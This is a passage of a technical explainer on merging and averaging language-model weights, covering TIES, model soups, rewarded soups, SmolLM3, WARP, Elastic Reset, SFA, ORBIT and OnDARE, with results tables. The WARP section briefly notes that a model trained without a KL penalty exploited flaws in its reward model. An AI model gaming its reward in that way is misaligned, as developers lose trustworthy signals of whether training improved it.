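TIES had a different problem, which came from electing signs. This stops opposing changes from cancelling, but with unrelated fine-tunes the cancellation was useful because it removed unhelpful changes. TIES did best with λ at 0.1, where it could do little harm or good. Its accuracy also recovered when it kept nearly all the entries, but that makes it almost the same as averaging, so the researchers kept the top 10% to make the comparison meaningful. They tuned these settings on the same kinds of tests that they report. This should have favoured TIES, because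 averaging gave much the same accuracy for any λ from 0.1 to 1.9 and so had little to gain from tuning.

Only a quarter of the individual fine-tunes beat their starting model, and on average they scored 1.11 points below it. Averaging twelve mostly worse models still produced one that beat the original, which fits the idea from Disperse-then-Merge that each fine-tune damages the model in a different way. The starting Llama models were already instruction-tuned, so this is a small improvement to an assistant, not a recovery of what it had lost compared with its base model. Hitit and colleagues also ran the benchmarks without chat formatting and didn't measure how well the merged models hold a conversation.

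Merging caused fewer problems when the models had distinct roles. Merging mathematics and medical specialists together did nearly as well in each field as merging only the specialists from that field. The choice of method probably matters more with many strong, well-separated specialists, as in the TIES experiments. Plain averaging is a sensible starting point for one or two vectors, or for a mixed set.

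### Vectors of unequal size

Equal mixing ratios don't give two training runs equal influence if one changed the weights much more than the other. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Google's instruction-tuned Gemma-3-1B. They trained one to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale, using about 9,000 examples, and the other to refuse disguised harmful requests, using about 262,000. They then merged the two copies in equal proportions.

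| Model | Correct harm grades (%) | Attacks refused (%) | Benign prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading model | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal model | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

Every merge kept most of the refusal skill and lost nearly all of the grading skill. The two task vectors were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, but the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector in every layer.

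In the toy example, if the second vector is five times as large, its entries after trimming are −1.5 and −2.0, and TIES gives a merged result of (−1.5, −1.1, 0). The first model's largest change, 0.5, is dropped because the second vector's −1.5 outweighs it and determines the sign. In the real merge, the refusal vector determined the sign in 73.5% of the conflicts. Trimming in the original TIES procedure does not favor the larger vector, because it ranks each vector's entries separately.

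Choudhary and colleagues then retrained the refusal model on only 9,000 examples, which cut the number of large weight changes about fortyfold. The grading skill was still lost under three of the four merging methods, which scored 10.5% or less. DARE-TIES reached 20.0%, but its merged model refused only 29.2% of attacks. These results suggest that the size of the weight changes doesn't fully explain the loss, but the experiment doesn't isolate size, because the smaller training set also made the refusal model weaker before merging (77.0% of attacks refused).

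A simpler explanation for part of the result could be that plain averaging halves the grading vector as well, which might leave it too weak to make the model grade prompts at all. Random guessing among four levels would score about 25%, so the averaged model's 12.7% suggests that it often gave no usable grade. Averaging the grading model with the starting model alone, at α = 0.5, would show whether the skill is lost even without the refusal vector. Rescaling both vectors to the same length before merging, which Choudhary and colleagues leave to future work, would test the effect of size directly.

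## Averaging several separately aligned models

Developers often run the same stage of alignment training several times with different settings, data or reward models, then keep only the best model. Averaging the weights of several models from these runs can produce one that outperforms them all and takes no more compute to run than a single model. But models aligned from the same starting point tend to lose some of the same skills, and recovering those skills requires including an earlier model in the average.

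### Uniform and greedy soups

*Model soups* describes two simple recipes for combining models fine-tuned from the same weights. A uniform soup averages all of them equally. A greedy soup is more selective:

1. Sort the models by accuracy on held-out data and start with the best one.
2. Try adding each of the others in turn.
3. Keep an addition only if the averaged model's held-out accuracy doesn't fall.

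A greedy soup therefore can't do worse than the best single model on the held-out data, although it still could on a new test.

In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet 72 times with randomly chosen settings. The greedy soup kept only five of the models. These are accuracies in percent, with the same five distribution shifts as in the WiSE-FT tests:

| Model | ImageNet | Average of the five shifts |
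|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble (averaged outputs) | 81.19 | 50.77 |

The uniform soup does slightly worse than the best single model on ImageNet. Some models were trained with high learning rates, which can put a loss barrier between them and the others. The greedy recipe leaves such models out.

The gains shrink when the single models are already very good. A greedy soup of 14 models, chosen from 58 versions of a much larger classifier, ViT-G/14, reached 90.94% on ImageNet, then a record. The best single model by held-out accuracy scored 90.72%. Greedy soups improved six of eight text classification results for two older language models, BERT and T5, mostly by less than a point.

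### What a soup keeps

It helps to split each run's final weights into three parts:

θ_i = θ₀ + s + e_i

Here θ₀ is the starting model, s is the change that all the runs have in common, and e_i is the part that depends on run i's settings, data order and random seed. The average of N runs is

θ₀ + s + (e_1 + … + e_N)/N

If the e_i are independent and each has variance σ², the last term has variance σ²/N, so a soup of four runs has half the typical random deviation of one run. The shared change s stays the same. Averaging a single run with its starting model gives θ₀ + α·s + α·e_i, which shrinks both the shared change and the random deviation.

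Suppose a weight starts at 1.0 and four runs move it to 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.6. The soup sets it to 1.4, which keeps the whole average rise of 0.4. If that rise caused the damage to the model's translation, the soup translates about as badly as a typical run. Averaging the soup equally with the starting model would set the weight to 1.2 and undo half the damage.

Experiments in *Model soups* are consistent with this explanation. Pairs of runs gained more from averaging when their task vectors pointed in more different directions, meaning that the runs shared less of their change. As with Fu and colleagues' split-data average, some of the gain could come from staying closer to the starting model. That is probably not the main reason, because the ensemble, which leaves each model's weights unchanged, did nearly as well as the uniform soup on the distribution shifts.

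The paper also derives an approximation for when a soup of two models beats their ensemble:

L_soup − L_ensemble ≈ ½·α(1 − α)·(V − C)

L is the loss. C is the curvature of the soup's loss along the line between the models, and V measures how much the models' scores differ across the answers that have substantial probability under the soup. The soup does better when the line crosses a clear valley in the loss (large C), and the ensemble does better when the models disagree on questions where the soup's probability is spread over several answers (large V). The approximation predicted the measured differences well except at the highest learning rate.

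Ensembling 20 runs that differed only in their random seed improved calibration, but averaging their weights into a soup did not improve it substantially. Hu and colleagues removed much of the calibration error that alignment added to Gemma by averaging the aligned model with its base model. Averaging with the base model therefore looks more useful for undoing overconfidence than averaging with another aligned run.

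### One model per reward

Model soups combine runs that have the same goal, but *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) averages models trained for different goals, such as one rewarded for complete summaries and another for accurate ones.

The usual way to balance two rewards is to mix them before training and maximise

(1 − μ)·R₁ + μ·R₂

where μ is the importance of the second reward. Every new value of μ requires another training run. A rewarded soup needs only one run per reward, all from the same starting model. The developer then interpolates between θ₁, the model trained on R₁, and θ₂, the model trained on R₂. Here α is the share of θ₂, and the developer can choose it after training, once it is clear how much each reward matters.

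For their language experiments, Rame and colleagues took LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned it to follow instructions, and used PPO to train one model for each reward. On summaries of news articles and Reddit posts, R₁ measured completeness and R₂ measured faithfulness to the source. The averaged models beat the chord baseline in both cases. To compare the whole curve with the one from mixed-reward training, the researchers measured the area between each curve and an ideal point, so lower is better:

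| Task | Rewarded soup | Mixed-reward training |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |

Mixed-reward training did about 8% better on news, and the rewarded soup did about 1% better on Reddit. That is a good result for the soup, which needed only two training runs, while mixed-reward training needed a series of them. But the models wrote only 16 to 32 tokens per summary, so this is weak evidence about longer replies, which give a merged model more text in which to become incoherent.

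The advantage also depends on how compatible the rewards are. In image captioning, rewarded soups did best with similar rewards. Mixed-reward training did better when one reward was METEOR, a caption score. Training a model on METEOR worsened its other scores. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that the method is likely to do worse with fully opposed rewards, partly because the models' weights would end up further apart.

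### When the line reaches the front

A rewarded soup can match mixed-reward training at every μ only if the best model for each mix is on the line between θ₁ and θ₂. Rame and colleagues prove this for a simple case. Suppose each reward falls off quadratically, and equally fast in every direction, from the model trained on it:

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i·‖θ − θ_i‖²

The constant η_i sets how sharply reward i falls. Setting the slope of the mixed reward to zero gives the best weights:

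θ* = [(1 − μ)·η₁·θ₁ + μ·η₂·θ₂] / [(1 − μ)·η₁ + μ·η₂]

This is a weighted average of the two models, so the line contains the best model for every μ. But the best α can differ from μ. If the rewards are weighted equally but R₂ falls three times as sharply as R₁, the best α is 0.75.

Real rewards fall faster in some directions than in others. The result still holds if the ratio of the two rewards' curvatures is the same in every direction, because the best α is then the same for every weight. When the ratio varies, the best α differs between weights.

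An extreme example is a network with two weights, where R₁ depends only on the first weight and R₂ only on the second, and both rewards are highest at 1. Starting from (0, 0), training on R₁ gives (1, 0) and training on R₂ gives (0, 1). The ideal model is (1, 1), but the closest point on the line between the two trained models is (0.5, 0.5), which is below the maximum on both rewards. Mixed-reward training could find (1, 1), and so could adding the two task vectors in full.

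The paper bounds how much reward the line can miss. Let M be the largest factor by which the two curvatures differ in any direction, and suppose each model beats the other by Δ on its own reward. When the rewards matter equally, the bound simplifies to

shortfall ≤ Δ·(M − 1)² / [4·(M + 1)²]

That is 3% of Δ for M = 2 and 17% for M = 10, and it never exceeds 25%. These figures hold only where the quadratic approximation is good, which again requires the models to stay close together.

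This front only covers the trade-off between two rewards, so reaching it doesn't remove an alignment tax. If both training runs damaged the model's French, averages of the two resulting models have probably lost it too. Recovering it would require adding the starting model to the average, with its own coefficient.

### SmolLM3's long-context repair

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a three-billion-parameter language model of the same name. Its developers averaged the weights of several aligned checkpoints, then combined the result with an earlier checkpoint to restore a skill the model had lost.

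The skill was handling long documents. After the main pretraining, the developers extended the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000. A technique called YaRN let it handle 128,000 without further training. The developers then trained it on about 140 billion tokens of reasoning examples, ran SFT, and finished with anchored preference optimization (APO), a variant of DPO.

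APO improved mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat, but the model had become worse on long-context tests such as RULER. Hugging Face traced the decline to the reasoning stage. The preference data also contained nothing longer than 24,000 tokens, so APO did not train the model on longer documents.

The repair had two steps. The developers averaged the APO checkpoints into a soup, then averaged the soup with a checkpoint from the middle of training that was still good at long documents:

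θ_release = 0.9·θ_soup + 0.1·θ_mid

This mix worked best of those they tried, and it recovered the base model's RULER score on documents of up to 128,000 tokens.

Averaging the APO checkpoints alone probably couldn't have recovered the loss, since they all came after the reasoning stage and shared the changes it made. It is surprising that a 10% share of the earlier checkpoint was enough, because on the chord baseline that share would recover only a tenth of the loss. WiSE-FT also did better than its chord baseline at the same ratio, but it recovered only about half of what CLIP had lost on the distribution shifts.

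The written account doesn't give RULER scores for the soup alone or for other ratios, so it's unclear how much each step contributed. It also doesn't clearly identify the earlier checkpoint. Hugging Face uses "mid-training" for both the context extension and the reasoning stage, but the reasoning stage caused the damage, so the checkpoint probably came from before that stage or early in it.

According to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), the developers caught the problem so late because they had started post-training before all their tests were ready, and RULER became available only a few days before the release. They call this a mistake and recommend deciding early which of the base model's skills to protect. Their reasoning-stage experiments had taken about a week, so a merge may have been the only repair they had time for.

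Training on fewer preference pairs might also have done less damage. The final run used 169,000, but Hugging Face found that training on as few as 2,000 also improved on the SFT model. Using fewer pairs still wouldn't have undone the harm from the reasoning stage.

### Soup of Category Experts

Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues (2025), at Meta and University College London, used soups to combine specialist models in *Souper-Model*. They started from the observation that a benchmark's overall score can hide very different strengths. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models call external tools, scores on the different kinds of multi-turn conversation are strongly correlated across models (0.96 to 0.98), but scores on basic multi-turn conversations and on requests collected from real users are nearly uncorrelated (0.07).

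Their method, Soup of Category Experts, finds categories with weakly related scores and picks the best model in each. It then tries every combination of weights in steps of 0.1, along with an equal split, and keeps the one with the highest average score. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Test and model size | Best single model | Equal soup of all | Equal soup of chosen models | Chosen models, tuned weights |
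|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, 70B | 78.5 | 68.3 | 78.4 | 80.7 |
| Tool use, 8B | 72.4 | 69.8 | 74.0 | 76.5 |
| Mathematics in several languages, 7B | 50.9 | 47.0 | 47.8 | 51.7 |
| Long documents, 70B | 27.4 | 27.4 | 27.9 | 28.0 |

Averaging all the models equally was worse than using the best single model in three of the four cases. A model's own score was also a poor guide to whether including it would improve the soup. The final 70B soup included CoALM, which scored only 54.5 alone. Leaving out a model that scored 62.3 raised the equal-weight soup's score by ten points.

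The tuned scores are somewhat inflated because Maiti and colleagues used the test scores to choose both the models and the weights. Three models allow 36 weightings besides the equal split, and the table reports the best one. Selection alone probably can't explain a four-point gain on tool use at 8B, but it could easily explain a 0.6-point gain on long documents.

The 8B soup also shows that averaging aligned models can recover a skill that only one of them has lost. xLAM, which made up 70% of the soup, was the best of the three models at tool use but scored only 28.5 on IFEval. The other two scored 67.8 and 56.0. The average of the three scores, weighted by each model's share of the soup, is about 39, but the soup scored 64.0. A second set of IFEval results in the same paper shows a much smaller improvement, from 45.0 for xLAM to 50.6 for the soup, so the size of the recovery depends heavily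 on how the test is run.

On MMLU-Pro, the three ingredients scored between 33 and 34, and the soup scored 38.9. Models with similar scores can therefore have different weaknesses. As in Disperse-then-Merge, averaging can dilute damage that differs from run to run, but not damage in the shared change s.

Averaging also helped in a broader test, although the soups were compared with the average model, which is easier to beat than the best one. Maiti and colleagues trained about 500 checkpoints, which had a mean tool-use score of 49.9, while about 100 random soups had a mean of 52.8. The soups' scores also varied less, with a standard deviation of 3.9 instead of 4.7.

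Maiti and colleagues advise against averaging checkpoints from different training stages, or aligned models with unaligned ones, because the result could inherit risks. They tested only finished, aligned models, so their advice is a precaution rather than a finding that such merges perform badly. SmolLM3's final merge did combine checkpoints from different stages.

They also cite Llama 3 and Cohere's Command A as released models whose developers used averaging during fine-tuning. By their account, Cohere trained seven specialist models from one instruction-tuned model, then chose each one's weight in the average using rules of thumb and a search guided by about 500 measurements. Command A's average combines skills that Cohere trained in parallel, such as coding and tool use, whereas averaging in SmolLM3 restored a skill that later training had damaged.

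## Averaging repeatedly during training

SmolLM3's developers merged finished checkpoints because it was too late to change the training. A developer who can still change the training can average the model with a previous one several times during training and continue from each average. In one recommendation system built on Google's Gemma, repeated averaging kept most of the model's language ability, which no single merge at the end could do. Where fine-tuning does less damage, repeated merging beats a single merge only slightly, and a lower learning rate can do almost as well.

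### How merging changes the path of training

Once training is over, both models are fixed, so averaging them once can only produce a model on the line between them. If training continues after a merge, later updates start from the averaged weights, so the final model can end up off that line.

Suppose a network has two weights that start at 0, and it does best on the new task when both are at 1. The first weight matters more to the task, so training moves it faster. Between merges, training moves the first weight 90% of its remaining distance to 1 and the second 20%. Each merge averages the model equally with its starting point.

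| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| After some training | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| After the first merge | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| After more training | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| After the second merge | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| After many merges | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Full training, then one merge | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Repeated merging keeps nearly as much of the change in the first weight as a single merge does, but only a third as much of the change in the second. If the second weight's change damages an older skill, repeated merging gives a better trade-off. It has no advantage if the damage comes from the weight that matters most for the new task.

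This resembles a penalty on distance from the starting weights. Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025), in *Forget About It*, show that merging trained weights z with starting weights θ₀ gives exactly the weights x that minimise

½·‖x − z‖² + [(1 − α)/(2α)]·‖x − θ₀‖²

Lin and colleagues found that averaging once after training usually beat such penalties, so it isn't obvious that merging repeatedly should do better than merging once.

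### Moving averages as anchors

Moving averages have another use in RLHF, where the KL penalty needs a model to measure against. For a response y to a prompt x, the training reward is

r(x, y) − β·log[ π(y|x) / π_anchor(y|x) ]

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the current model gives to the response, and β is the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the model's own responses, the log ratio is the KL divergence, a measure of how far its outputs have moved from the anchor's. The anchor is usually the SFT model.

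Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, use a moving average of the model being trained as the anchor:

θ_anchor ← 0.99·θ_anchor + 0.01·θ

If the weights move at a steady speed, this anchor trails them by 99 steps. The penalty therefore limits how fast the model changes, but not how far it can eventually move. By itself, a moving anchor protects less against forgetting than a fixed one with the same penalty strength.

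The moving anchor allows higher rewards than a fixed one. In tests on Gemma 7B, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 with a fixed anchor and β = 0.1, and at about −0.46 with β = 0.01. With no KL penalty, the KL divergence reached 200 within about 1,000 steps, largely because the model was exploiting flaws in the reward model. The moving anchor gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence from the SFT model, although the fixed anchor with β = 0.01 matched it at low divergence.

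Others have since adopted similar anchors. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses one in RLHF on a Gemma 9B model, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses one in reinforcement learning for language models more generally. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) sets its reference by interpolating between the current model and the initial one, and reports a better trade-off than with a fixed reference on all three of its datasets. However, it measures its own method's divergence partly from the current model, which probably makes that divergence look smaller than if it were measured only from the initial model.

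### WARP: merging between rounds of training

WARP combines the moving anchor with two kinds of merging. Each round has three stages:

1. Train two or more copies of the starting model separately with RLHF, each with its own moving-average anchor.
2. Merge the copies' task vectors with SLERP, one layer at a time.
3. Interpolate from the merged model back towards the round's starting model, usually with α = 0.3.

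The result is the starting model for the next round. The copies differ only in the order of their training prompts, but their task vectors are nearly orthogonal.

When SLERP gives two task vectors δ₁ and δ₂ equal shares, it simplifies to

θ_start + (δ₁ + δ₂) / [2·cos(Ω/2)]

where Ω is the angle between them. At 90 degrees, it multiplies each vector by 0.71, compared with 0.5 in plain averaging. Any change that the two runs share therefore ends up 41% larger than in either run, which may explain why the merged model earned a higher reward than both.

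The third stage shrinks the result, which makes the choice between SLERP and plain averaging less important. If the angle is 90 degrees in every layer, SLERP followed by α = 0.3 gives the same model as plain averaging followed by α = 0.42. Either way, the next round starts with about a fifth of each task vector.

Interpolating back gave better combinations of reward and KL divergence than stopping either training run early. Merging up to five copies improved this trade-off further. Longer training also helped at low divergence, as long as α was smaller afterwards.

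Starting each round from an interpolated model is a compromise between restarting from the SFT model and continuing from the latest model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) notes that restarting discards earlier progress, while continuing can carry over unwanted behaviors and leave outputs with too little variety for later rounds to improve.

Ramé and colleagues ran five rounds, then compared the results with models from the French company Mistral. They scored each pair of answers from −1.5 (much worse) to 1.5 (much better). These are the average scores against each opponent:

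| Model | Mistral 7B v1 | Mistral 7B v2 | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1 (Google's release) | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Moving anchor only | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, one round | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, three rounds | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, five rounds | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The first round of merging gained 0.05 to 0.07 over the moving anchor alone, the next two rounds added 0.03 to 0.05, and the last two added nothing. Three rounds took about 46,000 training steps across both copies, compared with 9,000 for a standard single run, so extra training may account for some of the improvement.

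The three-round model also beat Gemma 7B 1.1 on all six capability benchmarks, including GSM8K (66.8 compared with 55.6) and MMLU (57.6 compared with 56.4). But Google trained that release separately, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the original SFT model's skill WARP preserved. The KL divergence doesn't show this either, because it measures how much the outputs changed, not whether they got worse.

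### Elastic Reset: returning to a moving average

In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023) also keep a moving average of the model's weights, but they replace the model with it at regular intervals during reinforcement learning. After each replacement, they reset the average to the initial model. The method leaves the training objective unchanged.

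Each reset merges the model with the initial model. As with the moving average of CLIP's weights, the initial weights make up d^n of the average after n steps with decay rate d. With d = 0.995 and a reset every 200 steps, that share is 37%. The average restarts from the initial model after each reset, so the pull towards that model doesn't fade during training, whereas WARP's moving anchor drifts away from it.

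Noukhovitch and colleagues argue that reward alone is a poor measure of alignment training, so they judge methods by the trade-off between reward and drift from the initial model. Elastic Reset reached a higher reward with less drift in the same number of steps. They tested it on a small translation task, on writing positive film reviews, and on a technical question-answering chatbot based on LLaMA-7B.

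### A few merges per task

Kleiman and colleagues use a simpler schedule called Sequential Fine-tuning with Averaging (SFA), or Soup to Go in an earlier version of the paper. They keep a fixed copy of the weights from before the current task, average it into the model at regular intervals, and merge once more at the end. When they merge four times, they use α = 0.84 each time, which is about as strong overall as one merge at α = 0.5 (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5).

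They tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuning it first on mathematics and then on three legal tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. In the replay run, mathematics examples made up 1% of the input tokens.

| Method | GSM8K | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Before legal training | 74.8 | 35.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.1 | 91.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, half the learning rate | 70.9 | 90.2 |
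| One merge at the end (α = 0.5) | 72.3 | 88.5 |
| Moving average used only for evaluation | 72.5 | 87.3 |
| SFA with four merges | 72.3 | 90.4 |
| 1% replay, half the learning rate | 74.5 | 89.7 |

A single merge at the end of training recovers two thirds of the lost mathematics performance and keeps nearly all of the legal skill. Merging four times during training gives the same mathematics score and about two more points on law. The moving average, which never feeds back into training, does slightly worse on law than the single merge, so at least some of SFA's gain probably comes from continuing to train after each merge.

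Halving the learning rate without averaging does almost as well as SFA. Over five runs, SFA scored 0.65 points higher on mathematics and 0.11 higher on law, but both differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Replay kept nearly all of the mathematics score, lost less than a point on law, and beat stronger versions of SFA on both skills.

SFA helped more clearly on Llama 2 7B, where ordinary legal training erased nearly all of the mathematical skill. SFA recovered much of it and reached trade-offs that a single merge at the end of training didn't reach at any of the three ratios tested.

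Merging more often doesn't always improve results. On a sequence of four text-classification tasks, Qwen3-14B reached the same average accuracy with two merges per task as with four, at the same total strength. On long sequences of image tasks, merging near the end of each task worked better, because earlier merges seemed to hinder learning of the new task.

### ORBIT: merging when the weights move too far

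In *ORBIT*, Verma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested repeated merging on a harder case, generative retrieval, in which a language model reads the codes of products a customer has bought and predicts the code of the next one. They trained the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-1B to do this with Amazon product data. Its average score on eight language benchmarks fell from 35.7 to about 15.5, the score of a model with almost no remaining ability. Nearly all of this loss happened in the first 2,000 of 50,000 steps.

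Averaging the finished model with the original did not work at any ratio tested. ORBIT instead checks how far the weights have moved after every training step. If the distance exceeds a limit, it averages the model equally with the original and continues training. The main distance measure is the share of weights whose sign has changed, and the limits were 0.70% and 0.75%.

They compared this with SFA, merging every 2,000 or 3,000 steps. Each cell gives the average language score, then the percentage of customers whose next product was among the model's ten suggestions:

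| Method | Sports | Toys | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.7 / 0 | 35.7 / 0 | 35.7 / 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.5 / 3.8 | 15.6 / 6.6 | 15.7 / 6.1 |
| Penalty on distance | 15.8 / 3.5 | 15.7 / 6.1 | 15.8 / 5.5 |
| SFA, every 3,000 steps | 26.7 / 2.3 | 20.3 / 4.3 | 32.7 / 1.6 |
| SFA, every 2,000 steps | 30.3 / 2.2 | 28.6 / 4.4 | 26.4 / 3.6 |
| ORBIT, 0.75% limit | 29.0 / 2.6 | 30.9 / 4.6 | 25.3 / 4.4 |
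| ORBIT, 0.70% limit | 28.9 / 2.4 | 31.0 / 4.4 | 30.5 / 3.9 |

Only the methods that merged repeatedly kept useful levels of both skills. On toys, ORBIT with the 0.75% limit kept 76% of the language ability that ordinary fine-tuning destroyed and 69% of the retrieval skill. These sum to 145, well above the chord baseline's 100. SFA with merges every 3,000 steps kept 24% and 65% on toys, which sum to 89, below the baseline.

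ORBIT merged often at first, then settled to about once every 3,000 steps. This suits a task where most of the damage happens early, but the timing may not matter much. On the larger Gemma-3-4B, SFA and ORBIT scored nearly the same on language (48.1 and 47.9) and retrieval (2.54% and 2.58%).

Differences in training make the comparison with a single merge less clear. Ordinary fine-tuning used a peak learning rate of 0.02, while the runs with repeated merging used a constant 0.001 and trained for up to four times as long. The lower rate alone doesn't seem to prevent forgetting, because an ORBIT run with a very loose limit still scored only 15.8 on language. But a single merge might have worked better on a model trained at the lower rate, with tighter control of distance. The penalty in the table was also probably too weak to be a fair test, since it changed both scores only slightly.

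A developer could also keep both models. Retrieval requests have their own special codes, so it would be easy to send them to the retrieval model and everything else to the original, without losing either skill. Merging is useful here when there is room for only one model or when a single conversation needs both skills.

### Merging at every step

Lu and colleagues take repetition to its limit by merging inside the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights. Let θ_b be the base model, τ_SFT the task vector from the base model to the SFT model, τ_t the change from the base model to the current one, and Δ_t the optimizer's next update. If F is a rule that drops some entries and w is the weight given to the SFT model, a full merge at every step would be

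θ_{t+1} = θ_b + (1 − w)·F(τ_t + Δ_t) + w·F(τ_SFT)

Without the dropping, this is ordinary averaging with the SFT model. Lu and colleagues found it unstable, and it requires a copy of the base model in memory. They therefore took the accumulated change τ_t out of the merge, on the grounds that earlier steps had already merged it:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + (1 − w)·F(Δ_t) + w·F(τ_SFT)

OnDARE uses this update and drops entries at random, as DARE does, but doesn't rescale the rest. OnTIES keeps the largest entries and resolves sign conflicts as TIES does.

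The simplification affects how the weights move as well as the memory use. Suppose a weight is 1.0 in the base model, 1.4 in the SFT model and 1.5 in the current model, with w = 0.1, no new update and nothing dropped. The full merge gives 1.49, which moves the weight back towards the SFT model. The simplified rule gives 1.54, which moves it further away. The simplified rule always pushes in the direction that SFT took from the base model, even when the current model has already gone past the SFT model. OnDARE is therefore better described as reinforcing the SFT changes than as averaging with the SFT model.

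Lu and colleagues report the best benchmark average at w = 5 × 10⁻⁷, which adds no more than 0.05% of the SFT task vector over 1,000 steps. Even so, on the three test models, OnDARE's benchmark average was 0.2 to 1.2 points higher than that of ChildTuning, which drops updates without adding the SFT vector.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, OnDARE also did better than DPO with the standard optimizer, AdamW. It raised the benchmark average from 58.0 to 59.3, MT-Bench by 0.19 and AlpacaEval 2.0 by 1.57. A one-time merge had lowered the benchmark average.

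Two details weaken this result. More than two thirds of the benchmark gain comes from the test of whether replies stay in the right language, where OnDARE got about 16 more of the 244 prompts right. Most of the rest comes from tool use, and the other five categories together show no gain. The AlpacaEval figure is also uncertain. The paper's detailed results list a gain of 0.84 for OnDARE and 1.57 for OnTIES, so one table probably swaps the two. A gain of 0.84 would be only slightly more than one standard deviation of the judge's noise.

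Lu and colleagues also varied how often they merged while training Qwen1.5-1.8B, from every 5 steps to every 200. Less frequent merging lowered the MT-Bench score until it approached AdamW's, while the benchmark average fell less. They conclude that frequent merging matters more for reward than for preventing forgetting. But if they kept w the same, merging every 200 steps would also have added the SFT vector far less often, so the results may partly reflect weaker merging overall.

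OnTIES was most useful when the KL penalty was weak. At a low β, Qwen1.5-7B's MT-Bench score fell to 6.25 without OnTIES but stayed above 6.9 with it, about the same as the SFT model's score.

### Costs and when to merge repeatedly

WARP needs the most computation of these methods because every round requires at least two full training runs. The other methods add little computation but need extra memory during training. On Qwen3-1.7B, SFA's merges took 0.14% of the training time, and storing a copy of the earlier weights raised peak memory from 83.3 to 89.7 GiB. ORBIT's distance check needs only one bit per original weight, but the merge needs the full weights. OnDARE and OnTIES store a full task vector and work with LoRA only if the SFT model was also trained with LoRA.

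Replay needs far less storage than SFA but more training time. In Kleiman and colleagues' four-task test on Qwen3-1.7B, a set of 500 old examples took up about 0.3 MB. SFA reached 78.4% average accuracy in 117.5 seconds, and replay reached 78.8% in 133.0 seconds. Combining them gave 79.8% in 130.7 seconds, so a developer who has some of the old data can use both.

A single merge is still the sensible first test, because it needs no new training run and shows whether any weighted average of the two models keeps enough of both skills. If one does, repeated merging is likely to add only a point or two. Repeated merging helps much more when fine-tuning destroys the older skill early and no merge ratio restores it, but the developer must be able to rerun the training. Even then, it should be compared with a run at a lower learning rate.

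## Where linear interpolation breaks down

No single average of Gemma and the recommendation model trained from it kept both skills. Error can also rise between two models that share a starting point, and scaling up the changes from alignment training can ruin a model. Behaviour can switch abruptly at some mixing ratio, and some pairs of networks have no meaningful average. Identifying the failure helps because some are easy to avoid. In one case below, the equal average did far worse than both original models at following instructions, and raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 fixed the problem.

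### Models that solve a task differently

Fine-tuning one language model twice on the same data can produce two models with a loss barrier between them. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues studied copies of BERT that differed only in random seed, which set the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final layer. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A model can get many ordinary examples right by checking whether the two sentences share words. That shortcut fails on "The nurse called the plumber" and "The plumber called the nurse", so the researchers used pairs like this to identify which models relied on it.

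The five models that did best on these pairs and the five that did worst formed two groups. Loss on ordinary examples stayed low on the lines between models in the same group but rose on the lines from one group to the other. Models trained to spot duplicate questions also fell into separate clusters.

Measuring loss against the chord can miss some barriers. Suppose the loss along a line goes 1.0, 0.4, 0.9, 0.4, 1.0. It never rises above the chord, but there is a barrier of 0.5 between the two dips. The paper's convexity gap catches this by taking the largest barrier on any part of the line:

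CG = max over β and γ between 0 and 1 of B_chord(θ(β), θ(γ))

A model's cluster, based on this gap, was a much better predictor of how it handled the difficult pairs than the sharpness of its minimum. More training didn't reliably move a model out of the worse cluster. In the duplicate-question task, models near the edge of that cluster sometimes moved into the better one, but those near its centre moved further in.

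The BERT experiments compare two fine-tuned copies, so they point to a direct risk for model soups but are weaker evidence about averaging a model with its own starting point. Alignment training might create a similar barrier if it replaced the model's way of solving a task instead of adjusting it, but the experiments don't test that.

### When averaging no longer helps CLIP

Averaging can also stop helping without any barrier. Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, wanted to stop CLIP from learning to rely on backgrounds, such as the flowers that butterflies often sit on. They hid the parts of each training image that mattered most to its label and filled the gaps with pieces of another image. During fine-tuning, they trained the model to represent these altered images as the original CLIP did. These are the accuracies in percent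 for ViT-B/32:

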